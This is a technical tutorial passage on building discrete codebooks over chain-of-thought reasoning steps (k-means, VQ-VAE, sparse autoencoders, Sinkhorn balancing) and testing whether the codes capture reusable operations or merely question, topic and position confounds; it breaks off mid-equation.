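# Do Discrete Codes over Reasoning Steps Capture Reusable Functions? How to Build the Codes and Test Them Against Question-Specific Confounds

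## What a code over reasoning steps is, and what "reusable function" claims

Language models often write out intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. This text can run to many pages, and several groups have tried to summarise it by cutting it into steps and using an algorithm to sort the steps into a small set of labels, called codes. Some of them interpret the codes as reusable operations, so that one code stands for adding two amounts and another for checking a result, whatever the question is about. But an algorithm that groups steps by similarity may instead group them because they come from the same question or share a topic and its vocabulary.

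Two school arithmetic problems are enough to show the difficulty. In one, a shopper buys 4 bananas at $1 each and a loaf of bread for $3. In the other, a father buys a $40 coat and a $30 pair of shoes for each of his two sons. Both ask for the total, and a model might solve each in two steps:

| Step | Question | Operation | Place in the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bananas × $1 = $4 | bananas | multiplication | opening |
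| $4 + $3 (bread) = $7 | bananas | addition | closing |
| $40 (coat) + $30 (shoes) = $70 | coats | addition | opening |
| 2 × $70 = $140 | coats | multiplication | closing |

Suppose we divide the four steps between two codes, with two steps under each. There are three ways to do this. Grouping by problem puts the banana steps under one code and the coat steps under the other. Grouping by operation separates the multiplications from the additions, and grouping by position separates the opening steps from the closing steps. Only the grouping by operation gives codes that anyone would call reusable functions. The banana multiplication and the coat addition are real examples from *CIRF* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a system that trains models to produce codes in place of written reasoning. Its codebook placed them under separate codes, one containing multiplications and divisions and the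 other additions.

### From a sentence to a code

A reasoning step is one segment of the chain of thought, usually a sentence or a numbered item. To compare steps, an algorithm represents each one as a step vector, a list of numbers, often several thousand long. It treats steps as similar when their vectors are close together.

A clustering method, commonly k-means, then sorts the steps into groups. K-means starts with K points placed among the vectors, assigns each step to its nearest point, moves each point to the average of its assigned steps, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The K points form the codebook, and each step's code is the number of its nearest point. K is small compared with the number of steps. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried between 5 and 50 categories, while Lee and colleagues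 chose among sizes from 32 to 256.

The step vector can come from a text embedding or from the hidden states of the model that does the reasoning. A text embedding is the output of a separate model trained to give similar vectors to passages of similar meaning. Hidden states are the vectors a language model computes at each of its layers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Averaging the hidden states over the tokens of a sentence, as Venhoff and colleagues do, gives one vector for the step.

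### A simple picture of what a step vector contains

A rough equation helps in thinking about which grouping will win:

step vector = question part + function part + position and wording part + noise

The question part is what all the steps of one question share, such as the bananas and the dollar amounts. The function part is what all addition steps share. The next term covers where the step falls in the solution and how the model phrases it, and the rest is noise.

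Suppose the question part is +3 for bananas and −3 for coats along one axis, the function part is +2 for multiplication and −2 for addition along another, and position adds +1 or −1 along a third, with no noise. The two banana steps differ by 4 in function and 2 in position, so they lie √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5, apart. The two multiplications differ by 6 in question and 2 in position, so they lie about 6.3 apart. With two codes, grouping the steps by problem therefore gives the lowest value of the measure that k-means tries to minimise. If the question part shrinks from 3 to 1 and nothing else changes, the banana steps are still 4.5 apart, but the multiplications are only 2.8 apart, and the best grouping is by operation. The function part is the same size in both cases. A model's step vectors could therefore contain a perfectly reusable trace of addition, and the codes could still fail to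 reflect it because some other part of the vectors was larger.

The equation is an idealisation, but similar decompositions have been published. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) splits hidden states into a global mean, a position part, a context part (what one text's hidden states share) and a residual. The context parts clustered by document and topic, which is a concern for function codes. In GPT-2, an early language model, context parts had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 within clusters and 0.10 between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Context and position were almost perpendicular, at 0.05. The separation was much poorer for the later Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, with 0.60 within clusters, 0.47 between them, and 0.32 between context and position. Averages can split any collection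 of vectors this way, because the residual absorbs whatever does not fit. The split also has no term for function, so it supports only the question and position terms of the equation above.

A sum of parts describes hidden states well only if the parts do not depend on one another. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) make this condition precise in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, for small models trained on artificial sequences, each generated by a hidden task. A hidden state is close to "mean + task part + token part" when the interaction between task and token is negligible, meaning that a token contributes nearly the same vector whatever the task. This approximation held for sequences such as rolls of a biased die but failed for bracket strings scattered among random tokens, where no short summary of the earlier text is enough to predict what follows.

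For reasoning steps, the condition would require addition to contribute the same vector in a shopping-bill problem as in a probability problem. There is little reason to expect this to hold exactly. Functions also tend to occur with particular kinds of questions. For example, the steps that Lee and colleagues label "commonsense" include remarks about attics and beaches, which are unlikely to appear in an arithmetic problem. If a function appears in only one kind of question, clustering cannot separate the function's contribution from the question's.

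### Codes for the text and codes for the model

The source of the step vector limits what a code can describe. A text embedding depends only on the sentence, so if a pupil, a small model and a large model all write "$40 + $30 = $70", the three sentences get the same vector and the same code. Because this code describes only the text, it cannot distinguish a model that worked out the sum at that point from one that already had the total and was writing out a justification.

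A step's hidden states depend on the model and on everything that came before the step. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, labelled passages of mathematical reasoning with eight operations and fitted a direction in the hidden states for each. The same word had different hidden states depending on the operation of the passage around it. When they blocked a passage's first token from drawing on the 30 tokens before it, that token's hidden state aligned less well with the direction for the passage's operation. A code built from hidden states therefore describes something about the model that the sentence alone does not contain.

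It also describes the sentence, because hidden states carry information about the words. For Qwen3-8B, Jeong and colleagues compared how well different kinds of information identify the operation, using AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Position in the reasoning alone scored 0.718, the words alone 0.849, and the averaged hidden states 0.937. The hidden states do add information, but much of what looks like a function inside the model can already be identified from the words. Jeong and colleagues therefore treat their labels as approximate descriptions of what the text does, not of hidden computation.

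The two kinds of vector can group the same material very differently. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, clustered whole mathematical solutions from eight models, once by word statistics and once by measurements taken inside the model. They called a cluster topic-pure if more than 70% of its solutions came from one topic. They found that 81.8% of the text-based clusters were topic-pure, against 36.9% of the activation-based ones, and concluded that the text is organized by topic and the model's internal activity by approach. That conclusion seems premature, because some of the drop in topic purity may come from how they summarized the internal activity. They recorded how strongly each component of the network was active, averaged over a whole solution, together with a gradient-based measure of its importance. This summary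 discards the direction of the hidden states, which is where Song and Zhong found the topic clusters. The study also clustered only whole solutions, so it doesn't show how single steps would cluster.

Even a well-made code of either kind can miss when and how the model makes a decision. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze drawn in text, and interrupted its reasoning at many points to force a choice of move. In 753 decisions, the written reasoning contained an explicit commitment to a move. In 99.87% of these, the forced choice had stopped changing before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. A text-based code for "choose an answer" would mark the written commitment, long after the preference had formed. Hidden states might carry a trace of the earlier moment, but finding one would not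 show that the model's choice depends on it.

### Three claims of rising strength

Research groups define "function" differently. For Lee and colleagues, a step describes a function that takes the question and the earlier results and produces a new result. Venhoff and colleagues describe reasoning mechanisms, the individual operations that make up reasoning, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking. Goudarzi and colleagues mean the pattern of an entire solution. How broadly each function is defined affects the test. In the list that Jeong and colleagues use, all four banana and coat steps fall under "arithmetic computation", so a code that separated multiplication from addition would look like a needless split. Anyone who claims that codes capture functions has to fix the list of functions before looking at the codes.

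The most modest claim is that codes match functions people recognise (the match claim). For example, *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) groups the reasoning steps of a small Llama model on four data sets without any labels, then summarises by hand what the steps in each cluster do. Naming clusters after the fact is weak evidence, since a reader who knows that some sentences belong together will usually find something they have in common. Goudarzi and colleagues controlled for this by showing two language-model judges both real clusters and bundles of solutions drawn at random from other clusters of the same source. The judges found a specific shared approach in 82% and 77% of the real clusters, and in 6% and 11% of the random bundles. The match claim fails if people label the steps without seeing the codes and their labels agree with the codes no better than chance, or if the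 agreement disappears after controlling for the question behind each step. Adjusted mutual information and purity, two scores for comparing groupings, measure this agreement.

Reuse also requires transfer, meaning that the match holds for questions and topics that were not used to build the codebook. To test this, a researcher freezes the codebook and applies it to new material, such as questions about train timetables if the codebook was built from questions about bananas and coats. The transfer claim fails if additions in the new material are spread over many codes, or if the old addition code now includes many unrelated steps. New questions on old topics are an easier test than new topics, so passing the first does not show that the codebook would pass the second. Jeong and colleagues found that the directions they had fitted for Qwen3-8B still identified operations on two other sets of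 questions, with AUROC scores of 0.938 and 0.948. This is good evidence that hidden states contain information about operations that transfers across question sets. But their method learned from labels, so it could pick out a small function part that k-means would miss. Codes found without labels may not transfer as well.

The use claim is that the model uses what the code stands for. For an addition code, this means that whatever its vectors have in common plays a part in how the model adds. Establishing this requires changing the hidden states while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted; sorting and labelling are not enough. Venhoff and colleagues point out that the directions their clustering finds account for variation but may not affect behaviour. So they train a separate vector for each category and add it to the model's hidden states, a technique called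 steering. Successful steering is direct evidence about the trained vector, but only indirect evidence about the code that supplied its category.

The use claim is hard to refute. Okcu and colleagues could predict fairly well how decided the model was from hidden states near the end of a stretch of reasoning. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction of the same size. Replacing the entire block of hidden states with one from another decision shifted the choice to that decision's move in 20.8% of cases, so the location had some influence. The researchers note that the failed edits do not show that the model does not use the information. A convincing refutation would need edits that are shown to remove or swap what the code stands for, at a location where other edits change behaviour, and that still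 have no more effect than random edits.

Which of these claims must hold depends on what the codes are for. Codes can help people read and compare reasoning that is too long to go through by hand. Okcu and colleagues found that one cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the model's choice settled, against 5.9% of sentences at similar positions elsewhere. Reading of this kind requires the match claim, and comparing reasoning across subjects also requires the transfer claim. Steering a model requires the use claim, at least for the vectors that are added. Codes can also save computation by replacing written reasoning with a shorter sequence. On grade-school problems, Lee and colleagues replace about 195 tokens of reasoning with about four codes, plus short written results where these help. Codes used this way need not match any function a person would recognise, provided the answers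 stay correct.

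## Turning reasoning steps into codes

Building a codebook requires choosing where to divide the reasoning into steps, what to record for each step, which quantiser (the procedure that assigns vectors to codes) to use, and how many codes to allow. Each choice can change the size of the question part of a step vector relative to the function part, so an early choice can determine the outcome before any clustering starts.

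### Where to cut

Ideally each piece contains exactly one operation, and numbered steps come close when the model writes them. Lee and colleagues build CIRF on numbered steps. They put each solution into a numbered format, cut it at markers such as "Step 2" or "2.", and discard the 0.8% of solutions that do not fit. On grade-school problems the pieces average about 50 tokens. Lee and colleagues list the reliance on numbering as a limitation, and a model that writes pages of reasoning and revises it along the way may not number its steps.

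Any text can be split into sentences, which Venhoff and colleagues prefer as a compromise between single tokens, which are too fine, and paragraphs, which are too coarse. Okcu and colleagues split at blank lines and after full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, but not after the stops in decimals, coordinates or abbreviations. They merge fragments of fewer than ten characters with a neighbour. Their pieces average about 15 tokens, which can be less than one operation. For example, "He has two sons" and "so we double the amount" are separate sentences that together describe one multiplication.

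The problem with cutting only at paragraph breaks is that the longer pieces can span several operations. Averaging over such a piece mixes the function parts together but leaves the question part unchanged. In the coat example, the function part is +2 for multiplication and −2 for addition, so a paragraph that contains both operations has an average function part of 0, while its question part stays at −3.

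In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) split 44,662 reasoning texts from 12 models at recurring turns of phrase. They started a new piece at any sentence whose three-word opening appeared in at least 100 texts and three data sets, provided all three words were among the 2,000 most frequent. When they lowered the threshold of 100 texts to 50, many subject-specific phrases got in. They then embedded and clustered only the three-word openings, so the quantiser never received the names and numbers in a problem.

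Using only a step's first three words keeps out most content, but it also discards most of the step. Those words show how a model introduces an operation, which may differ from what it does next. The introductions are also hard to separate. Lee, Queen and Zou write that their embeddings distinguish "let me think" from "let me verify", but both phrases appear among the typical openings of a single code, "Initiating".

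### What to record, and at which layer

A text embedding needs only the text, so it also works for commercial models whose hidden states are not public. But two sentences about coats will have similar embeddings even if they contain different arithmetic. Lee and colleagues use text embeddings and then try to correct for the shared theme by centring the embeddings.

Averaging the hidden states of a step counts every token equally, and in "$40 (coat) + $30 (shoes) = $70" most of the tokens are content. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) instead uses the hidden state at the sentence's final token. That token is usually a punctuation mark, so its identity contributes much the same to every step, and the differences come from the context. Jeong and colleagues found that identical words have different hidden states in different operations, which gives some reason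 to expect the final token's state to carry a trace of the function. But the context includes the whole question, so the state still contains question-specific information. A model also uses its state at a full stop to predict what comes next, so the vector may describe the next step as well as the finished one. Comparing the two methods on the same sentences would take little work and is worth doing before choosing one.

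Other summaries discard more information. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) takes the last-layer hidden states of a step's tokens, computes the inner product of every pair, and keeps the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. The eigenvalues describe how spread out the token states are and in how many directions. They stay the same when all the states are rotated together, so the summary does not show whether a step points in an "addition" direction or a "coat" direction. Clusters of these vectors may reflect something real about the reasoning, but names like "intermediate verification" need independent support.

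A researcher can also train a network to produce the summary. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) compresses the hidden states of gpt-oss-20b with a network trained on a predictive objective, sorts the results into 64 k-means clusters and merges these into 12 groups. The same clustering gave less interpretable sequences when applied to raw hidden states or to two standard compressions of them. If this result holds up, the choice of vector matters more than the choice of quantiser.

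Using hidden states also requires choosing a layer. The first layers mostly represent individual words and the last ones the prediction of the next token, so most groups use layers in between. Okcu and colleagues use layer 15 of gpt-oss-20b. Venhoff and colleagues try six evenly spaced layers in each model and keep the one whose clusters get the best descriptions. For their smallest model, this was layer 8 of 24. That criterion favours clusters that are easy to describe, which can include clusters based on a topic, such as contract law, rather than on a reasoning function.

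### K-means and where it stops

K-means chooses codes to minimize the total squared distance between each vector and its code. In the four-step shopping example, grouping by problem gives a total of 20, grouping by operation 40, and grouping by position 52. But k-means stops as soon as every step is closer to its own code than to any other, without comparing all possible groupings. All three of these groupings meet that condition, so which one it returns depends on where the codes start.

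The usual remedy is to run the algorithm many times from random starts and keep the grouping with the lowest total. Lee, Queen and Zou use 30 starts. In the shopping example, this gives a reproducible result, but it is the wrong one for our purposes because the grouping by problem has the lowest total.

K-means also assigns every step to a code, whether or not the vectors form distinct groups. Okcu and colleagues tried HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and leaves isolated points unassigned. It left out 77.1% of the sentences. They chose k-means with 12 codes because it assigns every sentence a code, but the HDBSCAN result suggests that many sentences lie on a continuum that k-means divides somewhat arbitrarily. The normalised mutual information between the codes and separately produced function labels was only 0.131, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical groupings, so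 the researchers refer to the clusters by number instead of naming them.

### The VQ-VAE and its three losses

A VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder) also assigns each vector to the nearest code, but it trains two neural networks together with the codebook. An encoder turns the step vector v into a new vector x. The quantiser replaces x with the nearest code e. A decoder then computes an approximation of v from e alone. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced the method in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). The version in CIRF minimises

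‖decoder(e) − v‖² + ‖sg[x] − e‖² + β‖x − sg[e]‖²

where "sg" (stop-gradient) marks a quantity that the term treats as fixed.

The first term, the reconstruction loss, penalises the difference between the decoder's output and the original vector. The second, the codebook loss, moves a code towards the encoder outputs assigned to it. The third, the commitment loss, moves the encoder outputs towards their code. Suppose an encoder output x is 5 and its code e is 3 on a single axis. The second and third terms both contain the squared distance between them, 4, but the codebook loss pulls the 3 upwards, while the commitment loss pulls the 5 downwards with a strength set by β. Without the commitment loss, according to *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019), the encoder outputs can grow without limit and training can fail.

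Replacing the encoder's output with the nearest code is a discontinuous step, so it gives no usable gradient for training the encoder. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu work around this by copying the gradient at the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output, as if the replacement had not happened.

The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes a common variant that drops the codebook loss and sets each code to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. This is nearly the k-means update, except that training a VQ-VAE also changes the encoder, which moves the vectors to make reconstruction easier. Codes that identify the topic allow the best reconstruction when the question part is the largest part of v, so VQ-VAE training does not inherently favor functions over topics.

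*Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* reports that VQ-VAE codes for speech separated the sounds of an utterance from the speaker's identity. This is encouraging because the task is similar to separating functions from questions. But the evidence was qualitative, and a recording contains many sounds from one speaker, whereas a grade-school problem in CIRF's data has about four steps.

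### Codebook collapse, and what balancing costs

In codebook collapse, a few codes take nearly all the vectors and the others go unused. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) notes that it can be especially severe in large codebooks. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) explains that collapse happens because nothing guarantees every code a share of the vectors. A code that starts in an empty region is assigned no vectors, so it is never updated. For a VQ-VAE, even a good initial codebook may not be enough to prevent this. *NSVQ* (2026) first trained an autoencoder without codes until it stopped improving, then ran k-means on the encoder outputs to get the initial codebook. Once training with codes began, the encoder outputs kept drifting and the share of codes in use kept falling.

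Perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of the code frequencies, measures how many codes are effectively in use. With 32 equally frequent codes, it is 32. If one code is assigned to half the steps and the other 31 share the rest equally, it drops to about 11. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) uses this measure and resets inactive codes to an average of recent encoder outputs.

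Lee and colleagues instead balance the codes with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm. It starts from a table with one row per step and one column per code, where each entry is larger the closer the step is to the code. The algorithm rescales the columns so that every code has the same total, then the rows so that every step has a total of 1, and repeats. Each step then goes to the code with the largest entry in its row. Here is a small invented example with three additions, one checking step and two codes:

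| Step | Before: code A / code B | After balancing: code A / code B |
|---|---|---|
| First addition | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.81 / 0.19 |
| Second addition | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.66 / 0.34 |
| Third addition | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.58 |
| Check | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.11 / 0.89 |

Before balancing, code A has a total of 2.5 and code B has 1.5. Afterwards both have 2. Balancing prevents either code from going unused, but it also puts the third addition under the same code as the check. The original assignment was correct, and balancing broke it by forcing equal totals when additions were more common than checks.

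Some reasoning functions are much more common than others. In Okcu and colleagues' maze data, a language model labelled the sentences written before the model settled on a move. It classed 68% as reading the maze, 25% as solving and 1% as concluding. If twelve codes had equal shares, each would cover 8.3% of the sentences. Maze-reading would be split across about eight codes, while the concluding sentences would fill only about an eighth of one code, which would also have to hold sentences with other functions.

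The mix of questions in CIRF's training data can distort the codebook. Multiplying the number of training questions in each data set by the average number of codes per question gives a rough count of its reasoning steps. About 46% of the steps come from commonsense questions, 35% from a task about tracking flipped coins, and 19% from arithmetic. If each code covered the same number of steps and no code were shared between data sets, the coin task would get about 11 of the 32 codes and all of arithmetic about six. Codes can be shared, so this overstates the problem, but the number of codes available to a function still depends on how often it occurs in the training data.

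Research on images and video is divided on how much this matters. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) found that many common methods implicitly favour equal clusters and need class-balanced data to learn features that distinguish the classes. *Labelling unlabelled videos from scratch with multi-modal self-supervision* (2020) calls equal shares too constraining for real data and adapts Sinkhorn-Knopp to unequal shares. But *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019) found that equal shares did better than k-means on image sets with deliberately unequal classes, even when the imbalance was severe.

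That last result concerns performance, which can stay high when a common class is spread over several codes, but this spread is a defect for someone who wants to read the codes as functions. CIRF's answer accuracy is just as uninformative about whether the codes capture functions. It averaged 84.4% when the codebook started from Sinkhorn balancing, 83.3% from k-means and 83.9% from random codes. Balance also does not favour functions, since the groupings by problem, operation and position in the shopping example are all perfectly balanced.

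### A sparse autoencoder as a clustering method

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a vector from a few active features. In the Top-K version, an encoder computes an activation for each feature, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. (This K is not the codebook size.) The decoder adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its activation, and training minimises the squared reconstruction error. SAEs for language models often have tens of thousands of features or more. Venhoff and colleagues use far fewer and let three be active at a time, because they assume that one to three categories characterise a sentence. They use each sentence's strongest feature as its single code.

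Suppose the sentence "Let me recheck: 40 + 30 = 70" activates a calculating feature at 2.1, a checking feature at 1.4 and a shopping feature at 0.6. K-means would represent the sentence by one point. The SAE can represent it as a sum of features, which fits the idea of a question part plus a function part much better. In principle, one feature could represent the topic and another the function. But if the code keeps only the strongest feature, topic and function compete again. If the shopping feature were at 2.5, the code would be "shopping", even though the SAE had also found the calculation.

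### How many codes

The pipelines differ in nearly every choice:

| Work | Piece | Vector | Quantiser | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (CIRF) | numbered step | text embedding, centred | VQ-VAE with Sinkhorn | 32–256 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | sentence | averaged hidden state | Top-K SAE | 5–50 |
| Okcu and colleagues | sentence | averaged hidden state | k-means | 12 |
| Lee, Queen and Zou | span after a common opening | embedding of three words | k-means | 7 |

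Different operations have to share a code when there are too few codes, while too many codes split a single operation, and the split may follow topic or wording. In CIRF, accuracy was highest with moderate numbers of codes. Lee and colleagues also compared the codes' vectors in the finished model. The cosine similarity of the two most similar codes rose from 0.756 with 32 codes to 0.939 with 2,048, so the largest codebooks contained near-duplicates.

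Even a small codebook can encode topics. One with 32 codes cannot have a code for each of several thousand problems, but it can easily have one for money problems and another for travel problems. When topic accounts for the largest differences between the vectors, the first few codes will separate topics, and functions will appear only as the codebook grows.

Researchers also choose the number of codes by criteria that do not measure whether the codes match functions or questions. Lee and colleagues pick the number that gives the best answer accuracy on validation questions. Lee, Queen and Zou tried 6 to 11 codes and kept 7, because at that number a language model that sorted pieces by the codes' descriptions agreed best with the clustering. A more direct check would be to plot how well the codes match functions and questions at each number.

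### CIRF from start to finish

Two large models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, write solutions to the training questions of five data sets covering arithmetic, commonsense and coin flips. Lee and colleagues split the solutions at the numbered steps. An external embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turns each step, such as "4 bananas × $1 = $4", into a vector of 4,096 numbers. From each vector, Lee and colleagues subtract the average over all the steps in the same problem, because otherwise the problem's subject, here bananas, would dominate the vector. The next section examines this subtraction.

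The centred vectors go into a VQ-VAE whose encoder and decoder are small two-layer networks. It trains for 30 epochs as a plain autoencoder and 10 with the codebook, with β set to 1. Three rounds of Sinkhorn rescaling give each code an equal share of the fractional assignments, but assigning each step to the code with its largest fraction can make the shares unequal. The five frequent codes that Lee and colleagues list have between 2,635 and 3,528 steps each.

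Finally, each code becomes a new token in the vocabulary of the model that will reason with it, such as Qwen3-8B. That model is not used to make the codes, which are based entirely on text that Gemma and Llama generated.

### Venhoff and colleagues' taxonomy from start to finish

Venhoff and colleagues start from the hidden states of nine reasoning models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They have the models answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers many subjects, which yields 430,122 sentences, about 36 per question. They average the hidden states over each sentence at six layers and train SAEs with 5 to 50 features, in steps of 5, which makes 60 combinations of layer and SAE size per model.

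For each feature, a language model reads 100 of the sentences that activate it most and 100 random sentences from its cluster, and writes a title and description. Other language models then score the set of categories, mainly on whether the descriptions pick out the right sentences and differ from one another. The scores keep rising with the number of features, but the gains level off at 10 to 20. Venhoff and colleagues' final taxonomies have 5 to 15 categories, with titles such as "Arithmetic Computation" and "Answer Declarations".

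The language model that writes the titles is told that the sentences in a cluster share a function and is asked to name it. As Venhoff and colleagues stress, the SAE groups the sentences, but a cluster of sentences about one subject would also get a functional name.

### What the seed test establishes

An SAE starts from random values, so two training runs on the same data can end with different features. To measure the difference, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They paired the features one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 30% of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000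 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with about 33,000 features on a much smaller model. Agreement fell as the number of features grew. It was also higher in the middle layers than in the earlier layers or the last layer, which is a modest reason to work with middle layers.

Venhoff and colleagues applied the test to a 15-feature SAE on the 7-billion-parameter model of the Open-Reasoner-Zero family. They trained the SAE five times and compared all ten pairs of runs. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) had a partner with a cosine above 0.7. In the worst pair of runs 80% of the features matched, and in three pairs all of them did. Much of the difference from 30% is expected with such a small dictionary, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

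Another result in Venhoff and colleagues' appendix makes the 93.3% harder to interpret. They had hoped to use the cosine similarity between decoder vectors within one SAE to measure how distinct the categories were, but gave up because the values were consistently close to 1. If all the features of an SAE point in nearly the same direction, and another run's features point that way too, then almost any pairing of features will pass the 0.7 threshold. The problem may not apply here, because they don't specify whether the matching used encoder or decoder vectors. Reporting the cosine similarities of mismatched pairs, or repeating the test after subtracting the average feature direction, would show whether it does.

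Codes can agree perfectly across seeds without representing functions. A new seed changes where training starts, but the sentences stay the same. If the sentences differ most in topic, every run will group them by topic, just as repeated k-means runs on the shopping example keep returning the grouping by problem.

Some categories in the taxonomies appear to reflect topic. One of the ten categories for the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model is "Legal Findings and Conclusions", whose description covers rulings and excludes sentences that merely report evidence or raise questions. Its strongest example reports that a buyer has sued a seller and that the seller wants advice on arbitration. This sentence contains no finding or conclusion, so its link to the category is its legal subject matter. A person also named the 15 categories of the 7-billion-parameter model without seeing the titles a language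 model had given them. Where the two sets of names differed, the person's tended to describe subject matter, such as "Calculate physical properties" for what the language model had called "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues consider the language model's title the better description of the function, but the person may have noticed what the sentences in the cluster had in common.

A harder stability test would change the questions along with the seed. One could train an SAE on law and psychology questions and another on physics and engineering questions, then match their features. A code for checking a result should appear in both SAEs, while a code for legal findings should appear only in the first.

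## How the question gets into the codes, and how to remove it

The squared distances that a quantiser minimises help explain the "Legal Findings and Conclusions" category in Venhoff and colleagues' taxonomy. In the shopping example, the four steps have a total squared distance of 56 from their average. The question part contributes 36, because each step lies 3 from the middle on the question axis. The function part contributes 16 and position 4. Grouping the steps by problem removes the largest contribution, so it gave the lowest k-means total. A VQ-VAE and a small SAE also minimise a squared error, so they tend towards the same grouping. In a collection of word problems, the part that varies most is often the subject.

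Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, demonstrate the effect on whole documents. When they clustered congressional bill summaries together with senators' tweets, some clusters consisted mostly of bills and others mostly of tweets. They also sorted bills, executive orders and newspaper articles into 21 clusters and compared these with 21 policy areas, such as education. With one embedding model, removing the directions that predict a document's source, using a method explained below, raised the clusters' purity with respect to policy area from 0.330 to 0.483. The vectors already contained the policy areas, but differences between sources had taken up some of the clusters. With another model, on executive orders and newspaper articles alone, purity barely changed, from 0.289 to 0.290.

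### What a code can record instead of a function

Several properties of a step can take up codes in this way, and each has a typical symptom:

| Confound | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Question | Most steps of a solution share one code |
| Topic | A code's steps share a subject, such as prices, but mix operations |
| Data set | Nearly all of a code's steps come from one data set |
| Cue words | Replacing one word with a synonym changes the code |
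| Position in the trace | Nearly all of a code's steps have the same step number |
| Trace length | The same operation gets one code in short solutions and another in long ones |
| Writer | The same operation gets different codes when different models write it |

The clusters in *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Parupudi, 2025), which were made without any correction for the question, clearly reflect topic. Parupudi had GPT-3.5 Turbo solve 1,000 grade-school problems, clustered text embeddings of every sentence with HDBSCAN, and had a second model name the clusters. One is "Calculating total cost of items", with 26 sentences, and another is "Calculating total costs or profits", with 61. These labels mix function and content, because "total" suggests an operation but "cost" is a subject. The banana multiplication would fit either label. Adding 4 red peaches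 to 6 green ones would fit neither, although it is the same operation as adding the price of the bread.

The mixture matters because Parupudi uses the clusters to diagnose which kinds of reasoning fail. Each cluster has a correctness rate, the share of its sentences that come from solutions with a correct final answer. For a cluster of 11 sentences about combinations with restrictions, the rate is 0%, and Parupudi concludes that the model fails systematically at this kind of reasoning. In the text, Parupudi calls this cluster "topping combinations", which suggests a very particular subject. The model got 15.1% of all problems wrong. If the 11 sentences came from 11 unrelated problems, the chance that the model got all 11 problems wrong would be about one in a billion. If they all came from a single problem about toppings, the chance would be 15%. Parupudi's significance test treats the sentences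 as independent. The paper gives the number of sentences in each cluster but not the number of problems they came from, which is needed to tell whether the model is weak at this kind of reasoning or failed on a hard question.

Cue words can mislead in a similar way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature that seemed to mark planning but responds to nouns such as "process" and "question", even in a sentence about a moderator putting a question to a panel.

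Position is harder to rule out because hidden states carry much information about it. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) examines the hidden states just before each numbered "Step" marker and finds that they separate by step number, more clearly in deeper layers, particularly for steps 3, 4 and 5. The paper attributes this to accumulated computation rather than formatting. Whatever the cause, a quantiser applied to such states can sort steps by number.

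The step vectors in *How Hard Does It Think?* make this almost unavoidable. The matrix behind each vector includes the tokens of all earlier steps as well as those of the current one. For step t it is

M_t = H_1ᵀH_1 + H_2ᵀH_2 + … + H_tᵀH_t

where H_i contains the hidden states of step i's tokens, projected down to 128 dimensions. The step vector consists of the 64 largest eigenvalues of M_t. Adding another term HᵀH can never lower an eigenvalue, so all 64 numbers stay the same or rise with every step. A vector of this kind works much like a clock that counts tokens. Even a solution that repeated one operation from beginning to end would tend to pass through the seven k-means clusters in order, and a wordy solution would pass through them faster than a terse one. The clusters therefore confound function with both position and length.

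*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also represents steps with spectral embeddings, and ranks its named clusters by their typical position in the solution. On a set of questions about social situations, the names include scenario description, option evaluation and answer synthesis. The same clustering patterns appear in several domains, which the paper presents as evidence that the clusters generalise. But clusters based on position would also recur across domains, because solutions in every domain have a beginning, a middle and an end.

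Removing position altogether would be a mistake, however. A model usually chooses its answer at the end, so subtracting the average of all final steps would delete much of what marks "choose an answer". Okcu and colleagues leave the vectors unchanged and instead compare the sentences that commit to a move with sentences at matching positions in the same decision, which holds both position and question fixed.

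### Subtracting the question's average

Mean-centring, the correction that Lee and colleagues use in CIRF, follows directly from the additive picture. Write the vector of step j in question i as

v_ij = q_i + f_ij + r_ij

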